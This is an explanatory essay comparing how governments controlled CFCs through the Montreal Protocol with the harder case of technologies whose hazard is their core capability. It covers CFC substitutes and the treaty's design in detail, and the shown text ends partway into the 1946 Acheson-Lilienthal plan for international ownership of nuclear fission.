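# Technologies whose core capability is the hazard: how fission, gain-of-function research and cryptography were governed, compared with CFCs

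## Two kinds of technological hazard

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are the usual example of a dangerous technology that governments controlled successfully. These gases were once used to cool refrigerators and propel aerosol sprays, but they damaged the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. The damage was a side effect that customers had no use for, and manufacturers eventually found other gases for the same jobs.

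For some other technologies, nobody has found such a replacement. Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, releases energy that can run a power station or destroy a city. Gain-of-function research gives organisms new or stronger properties, and the disputed kind makes pathogens more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. Scientists do it to learn how dangerous a pathogen could become, but someone would need the same knowledge to make a dangerous one. Strong cryptography is encryption that nobody, including governments, can break in practice without the key. The same mathematics protects bank transfers and criminals' messages.

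These cases differ in how far the harm depends on the property people want. A by-product hazard is a harm that designers can remove at a tolerable cost while keeping nearly all of the technology's value. A core-capability hazard comes from the same property that makes the technology valuable, so removing the harm removes much of the value. The test is whether a feasible design can remove most of the harm and keep most of the value. "Design" has to include substitutes, meaning other products or methods that do the same job without the hazard. A refrigerator that uses a different gas therefore passes the test, even though none of the old gas is left.

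### An invented example

Suppose a spray and an explosive are each worth 100 a year to their users, and each does 40 of harm a year to everyone else. The spray's harm comes from its propellant, which the maker can replace with a harmless one at a cost of 5. The explosive's harm comes from its blast, which is also what quarries buy it for, so nobody can design it away. People can only use less of the explosive, and halving the harm means giving up half the value, or 50.

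| | Value | Harm | Cost of redesign or checks | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray, unchanged | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Spray, new propellant | 100 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Explosive, unchanged | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Explosive, half as much use | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Explosive, licensed buyers only | 90 | 10 | 8 | 72 |

The spray and the explosive have the same totals, but they differ in how much must be given up to remove each unit of harm, called here the cost of separation. Removing 40 units of harm from the spray means giving up 5, or 0.125 per unit. Removing 20 units from the explosive means giving up 50, or 2.5 per unit, which is twenty times as much.

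If people cut their use of the explosive by some fraction *f*, they lose *f* × 100 of value and spare everyone else *f* × 40 of harm, so the loss is greater than the benefit whatever *f* is. A cut is worthwhile only if the total harm exceeds 100, and then a complete ban is better than any partial cut. Rationing everyone equally is therefore never the best policy, assuming that value and harm are both proportional to use, which is a simplification.

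Real users differ, though, and the last row of the table accounts for this. Suppose a reckless minority of buyers gets 10 of the value and causes 30 of the harm. A licensing scheme that excludes them and costs 8 to run leaves 72, which is better than the 60 from doing nothing, even though the explosive is unchanged. The scheme works only if someone can identify the reckless buyers, and doing so is most of the difficulty in governing core-capability hazards.

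The figure of 40 may also obscure how the losses are distributed. A steady loss of 40 a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing 4,000 have the same average, but few people would treat them alike. The argument over fission and pathogens is mostly about rare, very large harms, so people who agree on a technology's benefits can still disagree widely about its harms.

### A difference of degree

"Nearly all" and "tolerable" are vague, as is the boundary they describe. A commenter on the forum post *What does it take to ban a thing?*, which looks to past bans for lessons about AI, asked whether regulation had ever significantly held back a hugely lucrative technology that had no alternative offering at least 90% of its value without most of its downsides. Ninety per cent is a reasonable threshold, though an alternative offering 89% would be little different.

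American courts have to draw a similar line when someone sues over a product's design. Under the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code's *Products Liability* chapter, the injured person must prove that a safer alternative design existed. That design must have been technically and economically feasible when the product left the maker or seller, and it must be one that would have prevented the injury or made it much less likely without substantially impairing the product's utility. Henderson and Twerski, in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, defend such a requirement as the majority position in American case law. They were the reporters, in effect the drafters, of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability, an influential summary of that law.

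The statutes also deal with products that fail the test. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Product defective in design or formulation* section, a design is not defective if the harm came from an inherent characteristic that ordinary people know about and that nobody could eliminate without substantially compromising the product's usefulness or desirability. That is close to a legal definition of a core-capability hazard. The Texas chapter lists sugar, alcohol, tobacco, butter and oysters among inherently unsafe consumer products. Under its separate rule for guns, a claimant cannot show that a firearm's design is defective by weighing its benefits against the danger of its being fired.

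The parallel is limited because these rules determine who pays after an injury, and a product that escapes liability may still be heavily regulated. The Texas rule on alternative designs also does not apply to toxic and environmental claims, so it would be no guide to a lawsuit over CFCs.

The member countries of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, agreed to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Decision IV/25* at their fourth meeting. Under the decision, a use of a controlled gas, such as a CFC, counts as "essential" only if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and there is no feasible substitute acceptable for health and the environment. The same gas can therefore qualify for one use but not another. The decision also has the treaty's expert panel review earlier exemptions and consider which ones should end.

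The test is worth repeating because its answer can change over time. When someone invents a substitute, a core-capability hazard can become a by-product hazard, even though the harm works the same way as before. Claims that no substitute is possible also deserve some suspicion, since they often come from the product's sellers. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), Du Pont spent years arguing that alternatives to CFCs were technically impossible, then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Those alternatives turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so a substitute may need the same test.

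A single technology can have both kinds of hazard. Fission produces unwanted radioactive waste, which operators can store while the reactor keeps making electricity. Whether this waste is strictly a by-product hazard depends on what safe storage costs. The chain reaction is also a hazard, but removing it would stop the reactor from making electricity. The two kinds of hazard overlap slightly, because spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which can be used in bombs.

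### Externalities and dual use

Economists would call the 40 of harm in the example an externality, an effect on people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. *Externalities*, Helbling's introduction for the International Monetary Fund, gives pollution as the traditional case and describes two classic responses. Arthur Pigou suggested in 1920 that governments tax polluters by the amount of the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the people affected can sometimes reach an agreement with the polluter instead.

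Pigou's tax works very well on the spray. If the government charges the maker 40 a year for the harm, the maker will spend 5 on the new propellant to avoid the tax. If it charges the explosive's users 40 between them, they will pay and carry on, because the explosive is worth 100 to them. The price then reflects the harm but does not reduce it. A tax that varied from buyer to buyer would do better, since the reckless minority would owe 30 for something worth 10 to them. But the tax collector would have to identify them in advance or catch them afterwards, and someone planning a bombing will not volunteer to pay. Coase's bargains have the same problem. Helbling explains that they need clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no party who knows more than the others. A person who intends misuse always knows more than the other parties, so the last condition fails.

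Policy writers more often use the label "dual-use". *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (Harris, 2016) collects several definitions. The European Commission's definition covers goods with both civil and military uses. Definitions from biology are broader. One covers techniques that could serve either medicine or bioterrorism, and another also includes accidents. The broad sense is more useful for comparing fission with gain-of-function research and cryptography, so here "dual-use" describes a technology that can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends.

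Nearly every technology is dual-use, as the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe write in the first sentence of *Dual Use Deception*. Ships are dual-use, but anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo vessel, so a treaty can limit battleships without restricting trade. A ship is still useful without guns and armour, whereas an encryption method has no separate harmful part to remove. A core-capability hazard also requires no bad intentions, since an enhanced virus that escapes from a well-run laboratory is just as infectious as one released on purpose.

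### Control without redesign

If redesign fails, a regulator has to work on the people and things around the technology. This is much easier where there is a chokepoint, meaning a material, facility, supplier or source of money that users need and a regulator can watch or withhold. When Harris surveyed the field in 2016, fewer than ten countries supplied nuclear reactors and the technology for making bomb-grade material, while most cyberweapons required no special materials or facilities.

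Six means of control remain, and governments usually combine them.

- Restricting materials. A bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. It is hard to make, so governments can license the plants and track the shipments.
- Restricting knowledge, by classifying it, by reviewing papers before publication, or by export control, which is a rule that requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. This works only until the knowledge gets out. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, notes that the main international export rules leave out software that is already generally available to the public.
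- Inspecting use. People may have the technology, and someone checks what they do with it. Nuclear safeguards, the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, are the best-known case. Inspectors may see more than they came for, however, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that this risk grows with the number of other things a country does with the same technology.
- Withholding money. A government that pays for most of the research in a field can stop paying for the part it fears. It has no such hold over work that is cheap or privately funded.
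- Choosing who may hold the technology. This can mean a licence for a laboratory or a background check on its staff. It can also mean a treaty that lets some countries keep a weapon and has the rest give it up, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does.
- Defending against misuse, with vaccines, software repairs or the threat of retaliation. Harris is doubtful about how far this goes in biology and computing, where attacking is generally easier than defending and it is hard to prove who did it.

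All of these measures leave the technology unchanged. Like the licensing scheme for the explosive, each is meant to keep most of the good uses and prevent most of the bad ones or, in the case of defence, at least make the bad ones less harmful.

### Questions to ask of each case

Which of the six will work depends on a few facts about the technology, including what carries the capability and who holds it. The carrier may be a gas in a cylinder, a few kilograms of metal, a gene sequence or a page of mathematics. Border guards have some chance of stopping the metal but very little chance of stopping the mathematics. Harris points out that nuclear technology began as a government weapon and that governments have remained central to it. Biology and computing were civilian first, and companies, universities and private individuals had a stake in them before anyone proposed controls.

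Breaches also differ in how easy they are to detect. Some are visible from a satellite, while others look exactly like permitted work until very late. Vaynman and Volpe use biology as an example of the latter, since some of the agents used in both medicine and weapons are microscopic.

Someone always loses when a technology is restricted, and the losers tend to be better organised than the public that gains. Harris reports that countries exporting reactors opposed tighter conditions on their sales, and that American biotechnology and drug companies opposed on-site inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. A substitute can turn such opponents into supporters if they are the ones who sell it, but without a substitute, someone has to outvote, pay or frighten them.

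The hardest question is what counts as success. For a by-product hazard, one can measure how many tonnes of the harmful substance are still produced and whether that number is falling. Success with a core-capability hazard is mostly something that did not happen, such as a country never building a bomb, and it is difficult to know whether the controls prevented it. Success also depends on the purpose of the controls. Harris separates preventing hostile use, limiting access and ensuring safe handling, and a rule can do well on one of these and badly on another. Any assessment should also include the value that people gave up. Banning the explosive would remove all 40 units of harm but leave no net benefit, whereas not restricting it would have left a net benefit of 60.

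## Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulfur dioxide, which are poisonous, flammable or both, so a leak in the kitchen could be fatal. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and two colleagues, working for General Motors and its refrigerator division, identified a replacement in CFCs, small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn, explode or corrode metal. They are odorless, have very low toxicity and boil at temperatures that suit a refrigerator. According to Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, DuPont and the other makers promoted further uses over the next four decades. CFCs propelled hairspray, expanded foam for insulation and food packaging, and cleaned circuit boards.

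None of these jobs required chlorine in the stratosphere, which holds most of the atmosphere's ozone. But the harm was connected to what made CFCs attractive. The gases were safe indoors because they react with almost nothing, and for the same reason almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, list atmospheric lifetimes of 52 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, the two most common types. Air currents can carry them up to the ozone layer well within that time.

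A refrigerant only has to be stable inside a sealed pipe for as long as the appliance lasts. HCFC-22 is CFC-12 with a hydrogen atom in place of one of its two chlorine atoms. The hydrogen allows other chemicals in the lower atmosphere to break the molecule down, so the gas lasts about 12 years in the open air and little of it reaches the stratosphere. Tonne for tonne, it destroys about 3% as much ozone as CFC-11. Chemists could therefore, at least in principle, make a refrigerant that was stable in the appliance but mostly broke down before reaching the stratosphere.

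### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ultraviolet light in the stratosphere splits CFC molecules and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom (O), forming O₂ and releasing the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. Chlorine and chlorine monoxide cancel out when the two reactions are added, leaving O₃ + O → 2O₂. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound, which is why gases that make up about a billionth of the air could thin the whole ozone layer.

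The damage is much faster over Antarctica. America's ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026), explains that winter winds circling the continent, called the polar vortex, trap air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Free oxygen atoms are scarce there then, so most of the chlorine recycles by another route, in which two ClO molecules combine and then break apart in sunlight.

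### From the first warning to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the warning in June 1974. It drew little public reaction until they presented it at a scientific meeting later that year and called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. These sprays then accounted for about half of the world's emissions, weighted by damage to ozone, and people could easily do without them.

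The aerosol industry responded fiercely. Andersen and colleagues report that one trade magazine suggested Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents. But a few companies broke with the industry, led by SC Johnson, which switched to hydrocarbon propellants and advertised the change. By the time American regulators banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had already stopped using them. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, while the rest of Europe continued to use CFC sprays.

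Growth in other uses of CFCs soon made up for the fall in their use in sprays. A 1982 report by the US National Academy of Sciences also made the threat seem smaller for a time. In March 1985 governments agreed on the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut anything. It mentioned CFCs only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer.

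Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that large amounts of ozone had been disappearing over Antarctica every spring since at least 1981. Scientists had not expected noticeable losses until the middle of the twenty-first century. Farman's team blamed CFCs and turned out to be right, although their evidence at the time was not enough to establish the cause.

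On 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it from its 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, fire-extinguishing gases that contain bromine, which attacks ozone as chlorine does. The treaty was meant to get stricter, and in 1990 its members replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the Protocol.

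### The terms

The Protocol limits each country's weighted total for each group of gases. The total is the sum of each gas's tonnage multiplied by its ozone-depletion potential, which is the ozone a tonne of the gas destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11. The treaty sets this potential at 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and 0.8 for CFC-113. It limits production and consumption separately, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so countries without CFC factories also had to make cuts.

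Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in refrigerators and 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in electronics factories in 1986. Its weighted total is:

1,000 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 1,400

A 50% cut leaves it with 700. It can reach that figure in several ways.

| | CFC-12 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,400 |
| Halve both | 500 | 250 | 700 |
| Stop using the solvent | 700 | 0 | 700 |
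| Keep all of the solvent | 300 | 500 | 700 |

The last three rows are equally good for the ozone layer, according to the treaty's values. If electronics factories find a way to clean with water, refrigerator makers have more time to switch. The government does not have to know in advance which industry will find the cheapest alternative. Halons had a separate limit, so a country could not cut the halons in fire extinguishers to keep more CFCs in hairspray. HCFCs had no limit until the 1992 amendment, so switching to them was especially attractive before then.

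Members of the treaty stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. These rules were effective partly because so few companies made the gases. *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018) cites a count of five firms in four countries that dominated world production, so a country that those four refused to supply had almost nowhere else to buy.

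The Multilateral Fund, which members created in 1990, also pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of switching from CFCs. If a factory line for CFC-free refrigerators costs $3 million and the old kind costs $2 million, the Fund would pay the extra $1 million. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), contributions had reached $5 billion by November 2023. Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the Fund's executive committee, and a decision needs a majority of both groups.

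Members can report their own failure to meet a target and ask for more time or help. A committee of ten countries reviews such cases, and its main sanction is to name the country and express concern.

Finally, members could still grant exemptions after the phase-out for CFC uses that met the strict "essential" test, and for years they did so for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to deliver the drug. They were more lenient with methyl bromide, a poisonous gas that farmers use to sterilise soil. Jehn's blog post on the treaty's lessons describes how American growers lobbied for an exemption wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed the phase-out by several years, even though research had already indicated that no such disruption would occur. Strawberries were among the main crops at stake. Having a substitute is evidently not enough if the people who would have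 to buy it help decide whether it is acceptable.

### Why joining paid

Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps protect it, so each would prefer the others to bear the cost. The economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed this incentive. In Jehn's summary of the argument, a country that stayed out lost access to chemicals it needed and to members' markets for its own goods, and this loss grew as more producing countries joined.

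For example, suppose there are ten identical countries, and phasing out CFCs costs a country 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 2. If all ten take part, each gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15. But any one of them would do better by dropping out, because it would save 5 and lose only 2.

Now suppose that an outsider also loses 1 in trade for every country that has joined. With two members, staying out costs 2 in trade and still saves 3, so nobody else joins. With four members it costs 4, which is more than the 3 it saves, so a fifth country joins. Staying out then costs 5, and the remaining countries soon follow. (Members would lose some trade with outsiders as well, which would raise the number needed at the start.)

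The difficulty is getting the first four. The negotiators dealt with this by making the Protocol take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so that no country had to act alone. American companies also had their own reason to want a treaty, because the spray-can ban had put them at a disadvantage. Grundmann reports that they complained of unfair competition from European producers who faced no such ban.

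Barrett's account is plausible for developing countries too, since some of them used CFCs mainly to make goods for export. In Thailand, according to Andersen and colleagues, multinationals producing for export accounted for 80 or 90% of the use of ozone-depleting solvents. It is harder to say how much the trade restrictions achieved by themselves, because the Fund followed soon afterwards and the Stimson Center credits it with helping to attract China. The restrictions were feasible only because CFCs were in a fairly short list of products. Jehn points out that fossil carbon is involved in almost everything countries trade, so the same approach would be much harder to use against climate change.

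### Did the substitutes come first?

The evidence is mixed on the common explanation that the Protocol succeeded because alternatives to CFCs were already available. If that explanation is right, the treaty was easy and offers few lessons for technologies that have no alternative. Much of the argument is about DuPont, the largest CFC producer.

Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an opinion piece, argues that the technology came first. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a CFC replacement in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980, seven years before the treaty. HFC-134a is a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC), a type of gas that contains no chlorine, and later became the leading alternative to CFC refrigerants. DuPont also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives immediately before and after the treaty was signed. In 1988 the head of its CFC division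 spoke of a market for a billion pounds of the new chemicals. On this view, DuPont could support regulation because it had substitutes to sell.

Edward Parson, a legal scholar who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks this view is simply wrong. In a long reply in Grist, an environmental news site, he agrees that chemists could list a couple of dozen plausible alternatives as soon as CFCs came under suspicion. But DuPont reported in 1979 that every one of them had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs, and would take ten years to develop. DuPont didn't call the alternatives impossible, but most people took the report to mean much the same thing. When the threat of wider American regulation faded around 1980, DuPont and its competitors stopped their research within a year.

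The threat returned in 1986, and DuPont repeated its 1979 assessment at a government workshop because it had done no more work since. This time environmental campaigners and officials stressed the more hopeful part, that several years of work and a higher price would probably produce a usable substitute. The industry said it could accept roughly a freeze on emissions. It then protested loudly at the 50% cut, but it was also putting much more effort into alternatives. In March 1988, after another alarming scientific report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to Parson, companies made the important breakthroughs from early 1988 onwards, after governments had decided on the cut and because of it.

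The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. A patent may cover a way of making HFC-134a, but a working refrigerator also needs a suitable lubricant, compatible seals and evidence that the gas is safe to breathe. Willi and colleagues, one of whom spent years at DuPont, confirm that the industry developed and tested HFC-134a in the 1970s but did not produce it commercially until after the Protocol. The remark about a billion-pound market also dates from after the signing.

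Parson's strongest evidence is that the companies stopped their research when the threat of regulation receded and resumed it when the threat returned, which is difficult to explain if they were simply pursuing a good product. In a rival account, DuPont had a secret breakthrough and the American government pushed the treaty through to help the company. Parson traces this account to a 1993 paper that repeated what executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, had said in interviews.

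However, HFC-134a was only one substitute, and Andersen and colleagues estimate that just 15% of the uses of ozone-depleting substances moved to other fluorinated chemicals. For the other 85%, people switched to a completely different method, stopped the leaks or did without the product. The dates for the main uses of CFCs, taken from Andersen and colleagues' history and from Willi and colleagues, vary widely.

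| Use | What replaced or reduced the CFC | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hairspray and deodorant | Hydrocarbon propellants, pumps, roll-ons | On sale by the mid-1970s |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaner made with plant extracts | Announced January 1988 |
| Foam food packaging | HCFC-22 (already in production) and hydrocarbons | Agreed May 1988 |
| Car air conditioning | Recycling equipment, then HFC-134a | January 1989, then the early 1990s |
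| Insulating foam | A process that halved the CFC needed | Announced December 1989 |

Sprays fit the claim that alternatives already existed, and the other rows mostly fit Parson's account. Sprays still made up more than a third of world use in 1987, weighted by damage, because most countries had not banned them. Much of the original 50% cut was therefore possible with products already on sale. Those products were not enough for a complete phase-out, which governments did not agree to until 1990, when the new methods were arriving. Existing substitutes seem to have made the first treaty possible, and that treaty then led to the new substitutes needed for a stricter one. Dialogue Earth quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin making a similar point, comparing the problem to the chicken and the egg.

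Willi and colleagues calculate that if governments had acted in 1975, the ozone hole would have been smaller and the recovery earlier. Their case is very strong for sprays, where they assume a 97% cut. It is weaker for insulating foam, where they assume that manufacturers could have halved their use of CFCs in 1975. Their evidence for this is the success of a process announced in 1989.

Cost was a smaller obstacle than the price of the substitutes suggested. In 1987 an expert group assembled by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. This was higher than DuPont's 1979 estimate. But a household refrigerator held perhaps 200 grams of the gas, so even at $8.75 a kilogram the substitute would have added only about $1.40 to the refrigerator's cost. Redesigning the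 compressor was more expensive, but manufacturers only had to do it once.

CFCs are therefore a less clear example of a by-product hazard than is usually assumed. In 1979 nobody could have shown that refrigerator makers would find a good replacement at a tolerable cost. But chemists had good reason to expect one, because they knew that cooling depends on how a fluid boils and condenses, which does not require any chlorine to reach the stratosphere. How a technology causes harm can be a better guide to whether a safer substitute is possible than what is on the market, particularly when the companies best placed to develop one have little reason to look for it.

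### Results

The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, stated in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Willi and colleagues review models of a world without the Protocol, which show severe ozone loss across the globe by the middle of this century. They also cite an American government estimate that full compliance will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States among people alive between 1990 and 2165.

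The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old gases last so long. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the official 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries keep to current policies. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026.

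The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of progress. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) described the 2025 hole as one of the smallest in recent decades, with peak ozone loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. A NASA scientist estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. The amount of chlorine and bromine in the air is a better measure, and it has been falling since about 2000.

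The Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that growing leaks from this source, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay full recovery of the ozone layer by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

Some producers have also cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen, although all production for ordinary uses should have ended by 2010. They noticed because the concentration of the gas in the air was falling more slowly than expected. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the emissions to illegal production and use in China, where authorities then took action against violators. Jehn writes that by 2020 countries had brought much of the problem under control.

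CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so instruments thousands of miles away can detect a secret factory's emissions. Finding the factory is harder, and the global South has few monitoring stations. The Protocol's members discussed building more there at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, but could not agree on how to run them or on new measures against illegal trade.

### The substitutes that warm the climate

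HFCs do almost nothing to the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, though less than CFCs do. Over a century, a tonne of CFC-12 warms the planet about 10,300 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tonne of HFC-134a about 1,400 times as much. Andersen and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2010 the phase-out was preventing the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times the reduction planned under the first stage of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Replacing CFCs with HFCs therefore helped the climate too, but fast-growing demand for air conditioning would have undone much of the benefit.

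In 2016 the Protocol's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to cut HFCs by 80 to 85% over the following decades. The cut is smaller than the one for CFCs because some uses still have no good replacement. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment by November 2026.

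HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, is the exception. Factories are supposed to destroy it, but air measurements continue to show more of it than countries report. At the Kigali meeting, the members asked their scientists to investigate further.

The treaty is also short of money. Its expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, according to a second report from allAfrica. The members settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

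## Nuclear fission: the 1946 plan for international ownership

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international agency control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The plan's designers had looked for a way to allow nuclear power everywhere while banning nuclear weapons, but concluded that the two involved too much of the same work.

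### What reactors and bombs share

A reactor and a bomb both depend on a chain reaction. When a neutron, one of the particles that make up atomic nuclei, hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus may split. This releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each split causes one more on average, the reaction continues at a steady rate, as in a reactor. A bomb depends on each split causing more than one, so that the reaction grows. If each causes two, one split becomes 1,024 after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty.

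Power reactors and bombs also use overlapping materials. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Most power reactors use fuel slightly enriched in uranium-235. Uranium bombs need a much higher share, but the same kind of plant can produce both. Reactors also turn some uranium-238 into plutonium, and reprocessing extracts this plutonium from spent fuel for use in a bomb or another reactor. James Acton, in his nuclear chapter for the volume edited by Harris, considers enrichment and reprocessing the most sensitive nuclear technologies. Most countries with nuclear power do without reprocessing, but few could run their reactors without enriched fuel.

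Producing nuclear power and building a bomb involve the same steps until late in the process. Ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute to explode like a bomb, and making a weapon from concentrated material takes specialised work that power companies don't need. But obtaining the material is most of the work of making a bomb, and a country could do much of it openly, as part of a power programme, without breaking a ban on bombs.

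### Why inspection seemed hopeless

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for talks at the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The committee recruited five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. The others were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which developed the atomic bomb, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. The consultants at first expected only to list the options, but after seven weeks they agreed on a single plan. The State Department published it that March, and historians usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

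In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious approach, which was to let every country develop nuclear energy, ban bombs and send inspectors to check. Inspectors would have to follow uranium from the mine through every later stage and know as much about each process as the people running it, since they could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. One large enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. The consultants thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also doubted that good scientists would take such a job, and feared it would attract the sort of person who had joined Prohibition squads.

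Rivalry between countries made this worse. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme, and its permitted plants would supply much of what it needed.

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international agency could lawfully mine uranium or make plutonium, any country that did either would be in violation, and inspectors would not have to work out its reasons.

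To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers, suppose that 100 countries each run an enrichment plant and one of them is secretly making bomb material. Inspectors have a 90% chance of raising the alarm at that plant and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at each of the other 99. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and about five false ones, so each alarm has only about a 15% chance of being right. Few governments would risk a war over such an unreliable alarm. If no country may have a plant, any national plant that inspectors find is a violation, although a hidden plant is harder to find than a declared one.

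### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it could help to solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough suitable plutonium or uranium-235, and turning either into a weapon. A plant that would need small changes before it could help also counted as dangerous. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would do the dangerous work itself and leave the rest to countries and companies, mostly under licence.

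| Activity | Class | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Making and extracting plutonium | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Research on nuclear explosives | Dangerous | The Authority |
| Generating power from "denatured" fuel | Safe with some supervision | Countries and companies |
| Running small research reactors | Safe | Countries and companies |
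| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Safe | Anyone |

The Authority would lease fuel to the licensed reactors and keep ownership of it. Its own plutonium reactors would also produce electricity. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, because the dangerous reactors had to make the fuel. An international monopoly would therefore generate about half of the world's nuclear power.

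The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries, because nobody expected it to defend them against the army of the country they stood in. If one government seized those on its territory, the seizure would serve as a warning to its rivals, which could respond by using similar plants and stockpiles on their own territory. But this arrangement would also put plants capable of making bomb material in countries that had none.

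The scheme relied on controlling the supply of uranium. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists then believed that rich deposits formed only under very special conditions. The consultants therefore hoped to avoid large-scale inspection of anything except raw materials. By the 1950s, uranium ore had proved more abundant than people had thought, and controlling all the mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory history (Summerscales, 2026). If governments had set up the Authority, it would probably have needed much of the intrusive inspection that its designers wanted to avoid.

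### Denaturing

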